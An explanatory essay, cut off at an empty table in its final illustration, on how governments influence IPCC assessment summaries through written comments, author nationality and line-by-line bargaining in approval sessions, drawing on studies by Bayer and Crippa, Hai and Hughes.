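# Government obstruction and bargaining in intergovernmental scientific assessments

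## How an intergovernmental scientific assessment is written and approved

An intergovernmental scientific assessment is a report on the state of knowledge, written by experts for the governments that commission it and help to produce it. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body of 195 member governments that has assessed climate research since 1988. Governments must agree to the summary of each IPCC report before it is published, so they can end up negotiating over a single sentence. According to one sentence in the summary of the IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions, nuclear power supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2005 and could supply 18% in 2030 if emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide cost up to 50 dollars, but safety, weapons proliferation and waste remained constraints. Austria objected, and the sentence was published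 with the footnote "Austria could not agree with this statement." Jim Skea, who has chaired the IPCC since 2023, reproduces both in his conference slides *Aspiring to consensus* (2025).

Most disputes of this kind are less well documented. How much do governments change what scientists report, and do they do it by rewording, by delay or by trading one passage against another? Does their agreement achieve something that experts writing alone could not? Most of the evidence comes from climate assessments, but the questions apply to other subjects too. States that compete over AI may one day ask an international body whether superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) can be made safe, and some of them will have reasons to want a particular answer or no answer.

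### From outline to plenary

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors are volunteers who assess published research, and governments are involved before the authors are. Under Appendix A to the IPCC's principles (IPCC, 2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts and officials draft an outline. All the member governments then decide in a plenary meeting whether they want the report. If they do, they settle its scope, outline, schedule and budget. These decisions can be contentious. Governments have argued since 2024 over when the main reports of the current cycle should appear, and in December 2026 they postponed the decision again, to March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

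Governments and observer organisations (universities, charities and other bodies that the IPCC admits to its sessions) then nominate authors. The Bureau of the relevant Working Group selects from these nominees and may add experts it knows from their publications. The IPCC has three Working Groups, on physical science (I), impacts and adaptation (II) and cutting emissions (III). Governments elect each group's Bureau, made up of co-chairs and vice-chairs, for one assessment cycle, the five to seven years in which the IPCC produces a full set of reports. The Bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, with at least one author, and normally two or more, from developing countries.

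Governments have only indirect control over who writes an assessment, and not all of them like this. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports Russia's complaint at the March 2026 plenary that author selection for the seventh cycle had been unfair to its government. That cycle has 664 authors, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*, which cites Climate Home News.

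The drafts pass through three rounds of review:

1. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
2. Governments and experts comment on the second draft, for at least eight weeks, and on a first version of the summary. Each government sends a single integrated set of comments.
3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary, shortly before they meet to approve it.

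Authors must take account of the comments when they revise, but they need not adopt them. Two to four review editors for each chapter, who cannot also be its authors or reviewers, help them with this. Drafts stay confidential until the IPCC has accepted the report. It then publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, which makes this the best-documented part of the process. De Pryck, whose study *Governmental Approval* rests partly on attendance at plenaries between 2014 and 2022, notes that authors and Bureau members use the review to find out which sentences would cross a government's "red line", and that this may lead them to censor themselves. Sentences that authors drop at that point draw no objections, so this influence is missing from the published record and cannot be counted.

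The Working Group then holds a plenary session, usually a week long and open to all member governments. Delegates go through the summary line by line while authors on the podium judge each request against the evidence and propose wording. In general, De Pryck writes, governments cannot change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are ready to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Governments still find ways to get sentences softened or removed. The full IPCC then meets to accept the result, but it cannot alter a summary that the Working Group has approved. The first text of the seventh cycle due to go through this process is a special report on cities, which governments will consider in Singapore in March 2027, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*.

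### Three documents and three degrees of endorsement

An IPCC report consists of several texts. The longest is the underlying report, whose chapters are written by author teams and each have an executive summary. The Working Group II volume of 2007 ran to 938 pages. An optional technical summary condenses the chapters under the direction of the Working Group's Bureau. The summary for policymakers, which is the text ministers and journalists actually read, is much shorter, and the Working Group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting it.

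Governments endorse these texts in different ways, and the IPCC gives each way a fixed name.

- *Approval* applies to the summary for policymakers. Governments have discussed the text in detail, line by line, and agreed on it.
- *Adoption* applies to the longer part of the synthesis report, the volume that draws a cycle's reports together at its end. Governments go through it section by section, a page or less at a time.
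- *Acceptance* applies to the underlying report, technical summary included. Governments have not discussed it line by line but agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

An accepted volume must carry the words "but not approved in detail" on its cover, and its lead authors remain responsible for the content. Acceptance is a light check, and a paragraph with poorly supported estimates of when the Himalayan glaciers would disappear passed through the whole procedure into the 2007 volume. The IPCC's leaders publicly expressed regret for the paragraph in January 2010. An outside review followed, and the IPCC revised its procedures.

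Approval of a summary means that it is consistent with the underlying report. The IPCC procedures also allow authors to change the underlying report after acceptance where this is necessary for consistency with the summary, so wording that diplomats settle in a plenary can oblige scientists to adjust a chapter. Authors must list these changes in writing, which lets anyone check them.

### What consensus means, and what happens without it

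In paragraph 10 of its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) commits to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus", but it does not define consensus. In practice, the chair presents a text to the meeting, and if no delegation asks to speak, the silence counts as agreement. Consensus in this sense means that no member government maintains a formal objection, so a delegation can let a sentence pass even if it dislikes it.

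Scientific consensus, meaning broad agreement among experts, is different, but the two are easily confused because the IPCC produces both. The confusion matters because advocates argue that a stronger consensus gives the IPCC more authority, a link traced in *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, while critics challenge the consensus to weaken that authority.

Paragraph 10 also covers what happens when governments cannot agree. They settle procedural questions under the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. If the disagreement is over a report, those who differ explain their views and may ask to have them recorded. Scientific differences go in the document itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the minutes of the session.

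On paper, a single objector cannot get a sentence removed, and the rule does not make deletion the default when talks fail. The Austrian footnote followed the rule as written. In practice, delegations do not like seeing their country's name in a summary and generally ask for a note in the minutes instead. Governments can also agree among themselves to delete the contested passage. De Pryck reports that this greatly frustrates authors.

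In March 2026 Saudi Arabia asked the IPCC to take all decisions by consensus, including procedural ones, and India also opposed taking any decision without consensus. The Netherlands opposed extending the consensus requirement, arguing that it would hamper decisions. Saudi Arabia's proposal would remove the only way around a procedural deadlock that the IPCC's principles provide.

### Why governments hold the pen, and what it costs them

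Governments had no such role in the IPCC's predecessor, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a panel of seven scientists that worked from 1986 to 1990. The WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored it. In 1988 the WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC and opened it to every member country of the UN or the WMO. Skea cites a lesson that Shardul Agrawala drew from the earlier group in 1998, that a panel's size and target audience must match the complexity of the problem. Governments had no reason to treat the advice of seven scientists as their own.

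That is an interpretation of the design, but the IPCC's own explanation is consistent with it. A factsheet revised in January 2024 describes endorsement as a dialogue between the people who will use a report and those who write it, and as the basis of the report's authority. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that the governments had approved the report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents".

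Once a government has approved a statement, other governments generally expect it not to question that statement elsewhere, above all in the negotiations under the UN climate convention. By approving a finding, a government gives up the freedom to dismiss it as the opinion of some scientists.

It is less clear how much a government gives up in practice by approving a summary. When the IPCC approved its summary on global warming of 1.5°C in October 2018, the United States stated in the meeting record that its approval confirmed only that the summary matched the full report and did not endorse all the findings. Saudi Arabia recorded a reservation about references to the national climate pledges that countries make under the Paris Agreement. Two months later, at the UN climate conference, these two governments, along with Kuwait and Russia, opposed a decision to "welcome" the report. The conference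 instead welcomed its "timely completion".

The rules only partly supported the American position. Under the procedures, approving a summary signifies that it is consistent with the full report, but also that governments have discussed and agreed to it line by line, which is hard to reconcile with disowning the findings afterwards. The expectation that a government will stand by the findings in other negotiations is political. Governments can defy it with some embarrassment, as those four did, and it probably holds best for those that least want to be seen defying it. But if approval bound nobody, it would be hard to explain why delegates spend a week on a few pages. They also have a newer reason to read closely, because campaigners have begun to use approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

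### Confidence and likelihood

Many of those arguments are about the two sets of terms that IPCC authors use to say how sure they are.

Confidence is a judgement about the quality of a finding, based on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees. It has five levels, from very low to very high, and authors usually print it in brackets after the sentence. For example, the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, gave a rating of "high confidence" to the finding that progress in aligning financial flows with the Paris Agreement remained slow. The rating means that plenty of good evidence points to the same conclusion, but it does not give a probability.

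IPCC reports express likelihood in terms with defined probabilities. Under guidance followed since 2010, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, while "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. For example, the sixth assessment found that, given the emissions implied by countries' pledges for 2030, warming was likely to exceed 1.5°C this century, meaning a probability of at least 66%.

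The terms let readers compare one report with the next. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007 it had "very high confidence" that the net effect of human activities since 1750 had been warming. The sixth assessment called human influence "unequivocal", a term that is on neither scale and is used for statements of fact.

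They can also produce sentences that hardly anyone can follow. Skea's example is a 2014 line on whether countries' emissions pledges for 2020 fitted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C. It described the pledges as inconsistent with cost-effective paths that were "at least about as likely as not" to meet the goal, then added that the pledges did not rule the goal out.

The likelihood scale gives delegates a convenient way to seek a weaker finding. Changing "very likely" to "likely" leaves the rest of the sentence intact and looks like scientific caution, but it lowers the minimum probability from nine in ten to two in three.

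### Who is watching

IPCC plenaries are closed. At the March 2026 session, about 330 participants, including representatives of 106 of the 195 member governments, met behind closed doors after the opening speeches. The IPCC's minutes are of limited use to outsiders. Germany, Belgium and France complained at that session that the draft minutes of earlier meetings did not name the speakers. Saudi Arabia opposed even counting how many had spoken for or against a position, and India argued that the number does not matter under consensus. The governments could not agree and deferred the minutes of three sessions.

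That leaves the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, as the main public source. It names countries and summarises their interventions. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) describes it as "reporting exclusively from inside" the talks and relies heavily on it.

The Bulletin's coverage is incomplete, however. When delegates cannot agree on a sentence or a decision, the chair moves the discussion out of the main room. It may go to a contact group, which is a formal side meeting run by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, or to a huddle, which is an informal gathering at the back of the hall or in the corridor. The Bulletin's account of the March 2026 session covers the huddles only through what the convener told the plenary afterwards.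 For instance, the vice-chair Ladislaus Chang'a reported after one huddle that participants supported adding an item to the agenda, but the Bulletin does not record who made concessions or what they got in return. Since the hardest cases go to these side meetings, the public record has the least detail where bargaining is most likely.

Templeton and Wilkins (2026), who wrote the Bulletin's issue on that session, list the European Union as its sustaining donor. The EU is on one side of the dispute over the seventh cycle's timetable, though this does not show that the reporting is slanted. The Third World Network, a non-governmental group that follows the talks from the side of developing countries, also reports on some meetings. Its account by Bomzan (2026), *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, describes how one contact group in Addis Ababa narrowed seven possible timetables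 to four, and presents the slower schedules as a reasonable pace that keeps climate science out of politics. The only sources on the huddles are the recollections of people who took part and the notes of the few researchers whom the IPCC has let into the room.

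## Why governments intervene, and what their written comments achieve

Arguments in the huddles go almost unrecorded, but the written comments on a draft summary are public, so anyone can check what a government asked for and whether the authors changed the text. Working Group III completed its latest summary, on cutting emissions, in 2022. The 43-page draft drew 4,954 comments from 42 governments and the European Union, about 115 a page, although the summary is not binding on governments.

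### Why a finding is worth the effort

Bayer and Crippa (2025) argue in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* that governments intervene because of the consequences a finding has once it is public. Governments struggle to act together until they share a view of the problem, and international organisations supply one. Once members agree on a finding, some policies become easier to justify and others harder to defend. The discovery that chlorofluorocarbons were damaging the ozone layer, for example, pushed governments to act against them. Such policies impose costs on particular industries and voters, who then blame their own government.

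A government that expects to lose from a finding can fight its effects after publication, in negotiations and at home, or try to change the finding while the report is being written. Bayer and Crippa argue that changing the finding is often easier. Governments usually have some room to do this because research results must be put into language that policymakers can use, and governments can portray the same evidence in different ways. Some governments also hope to gain from the wording. For example, a UN climate report that encourages technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air offers carbon-intensive industries a way to survive without giving up fossil fuels.

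Bayer and Crippa expect governments to try hardest to intervene where the rules invite them to take part, where the information could seriously damage or constrain them, and where it is hard to contain once released. The IPCC meets all three conditions. Bayer and Crippa also warn about highly technical fields, including cyber security and artificial intelligence, where an international organisation depends on governments for data, expertise and staff.

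Governments can intervene in good faith. A global report can easily miss local conditions, and a government that points this out may be improving the report. Bayer and Crippa deliberately leave motives open, so their data show how much a government cares about a passage but not whether it is obstructing.

The UN climate conference of December 2023, COP28, shows why the wording of a summary can matter later. The United Arab Emirates, which presided, claimed that there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels to keep warming below 1.5°C. A conference spokesperson said that this was simply "quoting the science". *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) notes that the claim relied on the IPCC's latest report. The Working Group III summary uses the term "phase-out" only once, to refer to emissions-intensive facilities.

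Hai attributes the gap to lobbying by fossil-fuel producers during the sixth assessment. China suggested replacing "the phase-out of fossil fuels" with a phase-down of unabated coal power (coal burned without capturing the emissions) and an end to inefficient fuel subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India preferred to remove the phrase. Governments bargained over what the summary would mention, and the host of a climate conference could then present the result as the state of the science.

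### Does firmer evidence end the argument?

Hai, a political scientist at New York University, tested the expectation that such disputes fade as the evidence improves. The results, published in the journal *International Organization*, were less reassuring.

Hai distinguishes two conflicts. In the first, large emitters prefer weaker findings, which imply smaller emissions cuts, while vulnerable countries with low emissions prefer stronger ones. The second is among the large emitters. Countries that industrialised early, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, point to the fast growth of emissions in China and India, while China and India point to the early industrialisers' accumulated emissions.

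Uncertainty should affect the two conflicts differently. When the evidence is uncertain, the United States and China share an interest in stressing the doubt and can set aside the question of who should pay. Firmer evidence removes that compromise and leaves them arguing over whose emissions the text singles out. Hai therefore expected more conflict among the large emitters as the science became firmer.

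The data come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's accounts of six approval sessions, three from the fifth assessment and three from the sixth. Hai linked each recorded exchange to one of 574 statements in the summaries. Governments that asked for a change counted as opposing the draft wording, and those that resisted the change counted as supporting it. In one fifth-assessment case, India and Saudi Arabia proposed a change that New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland resisted. A statistical model then used these positions to place every country on a single line, with Germany fixed at 1 and Saudi Arabia at −1. Countries that usually took the same side ended up close together.

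The United States was towards Germany's end of the line and India towards Saudi Arabia's. Small countries clustered in the middle, mostly because their delegations seldom spoke. A country's position correlated with its voting in the UN General Assembly, which political scientists use to measure support for the US-led international order. The UN measure explained 48% of the variation in countries' positions, while their emissions explained only 13%. The main conflict was between large polluters at different stages of development, and conflict between polluters and vulnerable countries was less common.

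Hai then compared 3,655 pairs of countries, statement by statement, using the confidence and likelihood terms the IPCC attaches to its findings. Governments that were far apart at the UN disagreed more often in the plenary, and the gap was smaller on statements the IPCC rated less certain. This fits the prediction, but the effect is small. The United States and Saudi Arabia, for example, agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22. For a pair of governments at the extremes of the UN scale, moving from the most certain statements to the least certain would change the outcome on about two of the 574 statements, and Hai describes that estimate as noisy.

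Hai calls the evidence mixed, and there are two further reasons for caution. First, the sample begins in 2013, when the main findings were already firm. It allows a comparison of more and less certain statements in a mature field, but it cannot test Hai's broader explanation that conflict changed as climate science became more certain over thirty years. Second, the more certain statements may differ from the less certain ones in subject. Records of which countries emitted how much are fairly good, so a sentence about them is likely to be both certain and about blame, and delegates may be reacting to the blame rather than the certainty.

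Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that strong evidence will end the bargaining. Strong evidence makes it harder for a delegation to insert doubt, but the delegation can contest which countries a sentence names, how it groups them and whether the sentence appears at all.

### Who comments, and on what

Bayer and Crippa studied the stage before the plenary. They divided the 2022 draft into 40 passages, figures and tables, counted each government's comments on each one, and compared the counts with oil capital per head, a World Bank estimate of a country's oil wealth divided by its population.

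Governments with more oil wealth commented more. Bayer and Crippa's model predicts about 3.3 comments per passage for Spain, which has oil capital of 30 dollars a head, 4.6 for Denmark (2,950 dollars), 8.6 for Norway (38,470 dollars) and 12.7 for Saudi Arabia (174,300 dollars). The relationship held when they controlled for the size of the economy, scientific output, delegation size and whether English is an official language.

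The figures for the richest oil states are rough, however. The 95% interval around the Saudi prediction runs from 5.5 to 29.3. After some exclusions, the actual Saudi total was 202 comments, or about five per passage, while the United States sent 540, France 393 and the United Kingdom 381. The most comments came from wealthy countries with large scientific establishments, and only some of these countries are major oil producers. Oil wealth predicted how many comments a government sent but not whether it commented on a passage at all. The study covers only the 42 governments that sent comments, which leaves out the other 153 IPCC members and any oil producers among them.

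The evidence on topics is more convincing, because it shows which passages governments chose to comment on. Bayer and Crippa examined passages on carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and burying it underground) and on farming, forestry and land use. A country whose industrial output was one standard deviation above average was about 40 percentage points more likely to comment on the carbon capture passages than a country with average output. The difference was about as large for agricultural output and the land use passages. Countries that eat a lot of beef were also about 15 points more likely to comment on land use.

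Governments with opposing interests can seek different changes to the same passage. The draft said that reaching net zero emissions in industry required, among other things, carbon capture "for remaining CO2", meaning what is left after other measures. Norway, a major oil and gas producer, asked the authors to delete those words, which would have left the role of carbon capture less restricted. Saint Lucia, a small island state, asked for a note on the technology's potential drawbacks. Both requests count as attempts at influence, but only Norway's serves a fossil-fuel interest.

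### How far the text moved

The summary changed a great deal during the written review. Bayer and Crippa report that it grew from 17,359 to 22,212 words. They also compared the versions using two similarity measures, on which identical texts score the maximum of 1. Levenshtein similarity, which reflects how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, was 0.51. Cosine similarity, which compares how often the texts use distinctive words regardless of order, was 0.75.

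Added text alone cannot explain the lower score. Judging by the word counts, it would have left the score at about 0.8 or above, so the authors must also have rewritten much of the existing text. Neither measure shows whether a finding became weaker or stronger, because a clearer explanation and a diluted warning would lower the scores in the same way. The scores also don't cover the approval plenary, which Mach and colleagues have studied by comparing drafts with approved summaries.

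### Whose comments succeed

In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026), the same two political scientists, examined how report authors responded to the same comments. They excluded the EU's comments, purely editorial ones, and those that made several points or concerned several passages, which left 3,646. Two assistants compared the draft with the revised version and recorded whether the report authors had changed the text to meet each comment and whether they had deleted anything. The assistants used a generous standard, counting any change that met the comment in wording or in spirit.

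The authors incorporated 31% of the comments, well over 1,000 in total, and 8% led to a deletion. The United States did better than average, with 37% incorporated and 12% leading to deletions. Germany reached 37% and 10%, and Australia 43% and 9%. Crippa and Bayer print ten comments picked at random. The authors acted on three of them, in line with the overall rate. Seven of the ten give an idea of the range:

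| Government | Request | Did the authors change the text? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Explain why solar power supplies half as much electricity as onshore wind from the same capacity | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Name specific carbon-pricing measures in place of a vague phrase | Yes, with a deletion |
| India | Delete the word "potential" | Yes, with a deletion |
| India | Add that the costs of deploying certain technologies are higher | No |
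| Saudi Arabia | Rewrite a "policy prescriptive" sentence on projected warming | No |
| Argentina | Replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options" | No |
| Norway | Delete "for remaining CO2" | No |

Most of the more openly political requests in this small sample failed, but a government can raise a rejected request again in the plenary, where the authors face its delegation in person.

### The effect of having compatriots among the authors

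Crippa and Bayer wanted to know whether a government does better when the authors who handle its comment work in its own country. The American comment on solar and wind power shows how they measured this. It concerned a figure showing that each had about 700 gigawatts of capacity in 2020, but that solar produced 3% of the world's electricity and onshore wind 6%. The United States asked whether the difference was due to the capacity factor, which is the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces, and suggested that the caption explain this if so.

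The authors rewrote the last sentence of the caption to explain that the shares reflect different capacity factors and that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar from the same capacity. Crippa and Bayer therefore recorded the comment as incorporated, without a deletion.

They then identified the people responsible. The caption cites sections of chapters 2 and 6 of the underlying report, and each chapter had twelve authors. Three of the 24 worked at American universities and one at an American national laboratory, so the share of American academics was 3 out of 24, or 12.5%. Crippa and Bayer repeated this for every comment. They count authors by the country they work in because, they argue, that country's government is the one that can help an author's career.

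Rich countries supply many authors and can also afford well-prepared comments, so a simple comparison of countries would mislead. Crippa and Bayer's statistical model instead compares each government's success on passages where it has many compatriots and passages where it has few, and allows for some passages attracting more changes than others. Each additional percentage point of compatriots among the academic authors raised the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points. On a passage about energy demand, where academics at British universities made up 12% of the team, British comments had an advantage of about 9 points. Where about a third of the team were compatriots, the advantage was about 20 points. The effect on deletions was smaller and only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Crippa and Bayer counted only the authors named on the summary itself.

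Nationality, the country and the passage together account for only about 12% of the variation in whether authors incorporated a comment. Belgium and Saint Lucia had high success rates despite having few or no compatriots among the authors.

Crippa and Bayer also tested 153 editorial comments, which ask only for cosmetic corrections. They expected no favouritism, since nobody gains from such corrections, and found none. They take this as a sign that nationality matters only where the content is at stake. But with so few comments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one they found for substantive comments, so the test adds little evidence.

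### Nomination as a channel of influence

These results make the choice of authors more important. Governments nominate authors but the Bureau selects them, so no government can be sure of placing a particular scientist on a particular chapter. For the sixth assessment, the Bureau chose 721 experts from 90 countries out of 2,858 nominations.

Countries with more research capacity still have more authors. In Working Group III, the United States had 23, the United Kingdom 19, Germany and Japan 16 each, and India 14. Together, these five countries had 88 of the 237 authors, more than a third. If having compatriots among the authors helps a government's comments succeed, these governments have an advantage without having to arrange it.

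Crippa and Bayer found no sign that governments deliberately exploit having compatriots among the writers. Across every combination of 42 governments and 152 passages, governments were no more likely to comment on passages their compatriots were writing.

### Careers or pressure

Crippa and Bayer think authors favour comments from their home governments because it may help their careers, not because governments pressure them. Governments appoint people to expert commissions, nominate candidates for international posts and decide which research areas receive public money. A report that stresses an author's field can help bring money to it.

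To support this, they surveyed authors from the fifth and sixth assessments in late 2025. Of the 1,201 invited, 225 (19%) replied. Of these, 60% had joined partly to become more visible as researchers, 26% to build a record for future appointments and 27% to shape research funding. Two thirds agreed that IPCC reports influence national research strategies. Almost half had experienced, or heard colleagues describe, a conflict between the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research. Only 10% considered the summaries purely scientific. These answers show that the motives exist, but not that anyone accepted a comment because of them.

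The survey also included an experiment in which each author read six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment. One comment, for example, called a statement on cutting fossil-fuel emissions "policy prescriptive" and asked the authors to remove the word "must". Half of the comments carried the name of the government of the country where the respondent worked, and the other half carried the name of another government chosen at random. The 167 authors in the analysis would have changed the text in response to about 54% of the comments from abroad and about 48% of those from home. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the prediction that Crippa and Bayer had registered in advance.

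Crippa and Bayer attribute this result to differences between the experiment and a real review. In a real review, authors can cite the underlying report to justify a change, and they decide as a team, so nobody can tell who was lenient. In the experiment, each author decided alone and without the report, so some may have taken care not to look like loyal nationalists. This explanation is plausible, but Crippa and Bayer acknowledge that they arrived at it after seeing the results. They also estimate that they would have needed about 400 respondents to detect an effect of the size they observed, so the experiment neither confirms favouritism nor rules it out.

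Crippa and Bayer argue against direct pressure on the grounds that, if governments pressed authors directly, authors on a government payroll should show the most favouritism. They find a clear effect for academics and none for a group made up of ministry staff, employees of international organisations, people in the private sector and others. But the estimates are closer than this suggests, since each percentage point of compatriots added about 0.7 points to a comment's chances among academics and 0.5 points in the other group, whose estimate is less precise. When Crippa and Bayer dropped the comments on which their assistants had disagreed, both figures were about 0.6 points and statistically significant. The data do not show whether careers or direct pressure explain the favouritism, though the career explanation remains a reasonable hypothesis.

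### An accepted comment may be a correct one

A more basic difficulty is that Crippa and Bayer treat the draft before government review as an approximation of what the science says, and a change that favours an author's home government as a bias. But drafts contain mistakes and unclear sentences, and governments employ people who can spot them. For example, the American comment on solar and wind power counts in the data as a success for a government with its own nationals on the author team, but it pointed out a real gap in a caption, and the new sentence is more informative than the old one.

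Expertise could produce the whole pattern without any favouritism. If British universities are strong in research on energy demand, the Bureau will choose more British authors for that chapter. British officials, who can consult the same universities, will also send better comments on it, and those comments will succeed more often. Comparing a country with itself does not solve this, because its expertise varies by topic, as does its share of authors. Crippa and Bayer controlled for the length, readability and technical vocabulary of the comments, but none of these measures whether a comment was right.

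An author may also understand a comment from their own government more easily because they know the policies and national research behind it. This would still give that government an unfair advantage over those without authors on the team, but it would not make the report less accurate.

A better test would ask independent experts to judge the comments against the underlying report without knowing which government sent them. If weak comments succeeded more often when they came from an author's own country, the case for bias would be much stronger. One report author told Crippa and Bayer that governments are "sometimes correct" that a nuance is in the underlying report, and that at other times "they just bring their politics".

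## Line-by-line approval: how a sentence is weakened, moved or deleted

A request that the authors rejected in writing can still hold up the whole text during the approval session. Delegates from 107 governments went through Working Group III's draft summary on cutting emissions in an especially contentious session in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014. *Summary of the Twelfth Session of Working Group III* (Gutiérrez, Kosolapova and colleagues, 2014), written for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, covers the session in enough detail to trace single sentences from the draft to the published text.

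### One sentence, from the screen to agreement

Drawing on interviews with participants, Hughes (2024) explains in *The Politics of Approval* that governments often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens. A screen at the front of the hall shows the passage under discussion. The authors responsible explain what they have revised, and delegates then ask for the floor. The chair presses delegates for concrete wording, which the authors check against the underlying report.

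In Berlin, the section on emission trends began with the statement that greenhouse gas emissions had grown faster between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the three previous decades. China and Canada questioned whether this was accurate, and Saudi Arabia and India wanted the sentence to cover a longer period. An author explained that the sentence was about growth, which had been highest in the last decade. Canada, with Saudi support, then proposed saying only that emissions had risen in each of the past four decades, which would have removed the finding that growth had accelerated. Norway, Germany, Luxembourg and Ireland wanted to keep the draft wording.

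After informal consultations, the authors returned with a new version, and the plenary agreed to it. It said emissions had "continued to increase" since 1970, "with larger absolute decadal increases toward the end of this period". This wording is accurate and still includes the acceleration, but makes it hard to notice. The acceleration remained clearer in another sentence, which puts average growth at 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2010, compared with 1.3% a year from 1970 to 2000.

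Harder cases go to a contact group or a huddle, where delegates question the authors about what a term means and what it might imply in the climate negotiations. The authors may leave the room to redraft the sentence or consult colleagues who wrote the chapter. Delegates sometimes send a photograph of the new wording to their capital or phone a minister for instructions. The agreed text then returns to the plenary, which can accept it, adjust it or reopen the dispute.

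### The moves available to a government

A delegation can attack a sentence by calling it policy-prescriptive. IPCC reports may not tell governments what to do, so a delegation that persuades others that a sentence does this can present its deletion as enforcement of the rules. An earlier Berlin draft mentioned the opening up of markets in a passage on developing new technologies. Some developing countries called this prescriptive, and the contact group agreed on wording that left it out.

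A delegation can also ask for balance. The Berlin draft said that the private sector could play an important role in cutting emissions, given the right conditions. Malaysia, supported by Bolivia, pointed out that companies also cause emissions. The published sentence describes the private sector as central to both causing and cutting emissions. The change made the summary more accurate.

A challenge to a confidence rating can weaken a sentence without lowering the rating. In the Berlin draft, the authors stated with high confidence that more than half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, dated from the last 40 years. China questioned the rating because emissions from forests and land use are so uncertain. The authors replied that the general statement held even though the exact quantities were uncertain. After further talks, they kept "high confidence",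 removed the quantities and changed "more than half" to "about half".

Caveats are difficult to oppose because they are usually true. When the Berlin plenary discussed future emissions scenarios, Saudi Arabia asked for a reference to uncertainty. Luxembourg and Switzerland objected that the paragraph already contained one. A small group of Bolivia, Saudi Arabia and the authors settled the dispute by adding that "uncertainties and model limitations exist" and that developments outside the range are possible. Each addition is harmless on its own, but a reader who finds one in every paragraph may conclude that the authors know less than they do.

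Governments can also move a term out of the main text. The Berlin draft called climate change a global commons problem, which means that everyone uses the atmosphere and nobody has enough reason to protect it alone. Some governments feared that the phrase would carry legal implications. The published text instead describes a "collective action problem at the global scale". The original term appears only in a footnote, which says that social scientists use it but that it implies nothing about legal arrangements or how to share the effort.

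Finally, a delegation can use up the session's time. It can intervene constantly, reopen passages already approved, or skip a huddle and then object to the result because it took no part. Hughes describes Saudi Arabia using the last of these tactics at the 1995 Madrid session on the physical science. Near the end of a session, the chair needs an approved text, and dropping a passage is the quickest way to get one. But a delegation that delays too often loses goodwill, and its later requests are less likely to succeed.

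### Countermoves and their limits

Authors can refuse wording that the underlying report does not support. In Berlin the United States wanted the summary to say that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25% of cumulative emissions since 1970. An author answered that researchers had not calculated cumulative totals for these gases to the same degree, and that the percentage would depend on the period and the method of comparison. The published sentence gives their share as about 25% of emissions annually since 1970.

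This power works better against additions than against deletions. A summary that leaves out a true sentence is still consistent with the underlying report, so authors who object to a deletion cannot say the remaining text is wrong. They can threaten to walk out, to take their names off the report or to publish what the governments removed. Hughes regards these acts as largely symbolic, with more effect among scientists than on governments.

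Other governments can threaten to publish the sentence with a footnote that names the objector. In Madrid, the Saudi delegation had become isolated and dropped its objection when it faced being the only country in the footnote.

Publicity can have a similar effect. When several governments in Berlin tried to change a sentence about fossil fuels, Pachauri, the IPCC chair, warned them of a headline saying that the sentence had disappeared "at the behest of a few countries". Outside accounts add to this pressure, but the Bulletin does not report who said what in the side meetings, so governments can be difficult there with less risk of publicity.

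Long approval sessions also favour large delegations. Of the 177 countries that had attended at least one approval of an IPCC synthesis report, 104 had sent a single delegate. Contact groups can run at the same time and continue into the night, in English after the interpreters leave. A lone delegate can attend only one group at a time and, near the end, may have to miss discussions to sleep. A government that wants a sentence removed can therefore gain by waiting, because its opponents may be absent when the text is discussed again.

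Larger delegations do not always intervene more, however. Japan brings an average of 15 people but intervened much less than India, whose average is below three. By Hughes's count, India made 15% of the recorded interventions at the three Working Group sessions of the sixth assessment, compared with 24% for the EU and its members, 11% for Saudi Arabia and 9% for the United States. Small island states pool their efforts. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four people to the approval of the last synthesis report, three of them from Climate Analytics, a research institute.

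### The default outcome: an illustration

All these moves depend on what happens to a sentence when governments fail to agree on it. The sentence can be deleted, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's release *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) confirms.

In this invented example, a draft sentence has a strength of 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 0 means the summary does not mention the finding. Government A would accept a strength of up to 10, B up to 8, C up to 6 and D up to 3. A, B and C would each prefer a weak sentence to none.

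| What happens if the four disagree | Strength of the published sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
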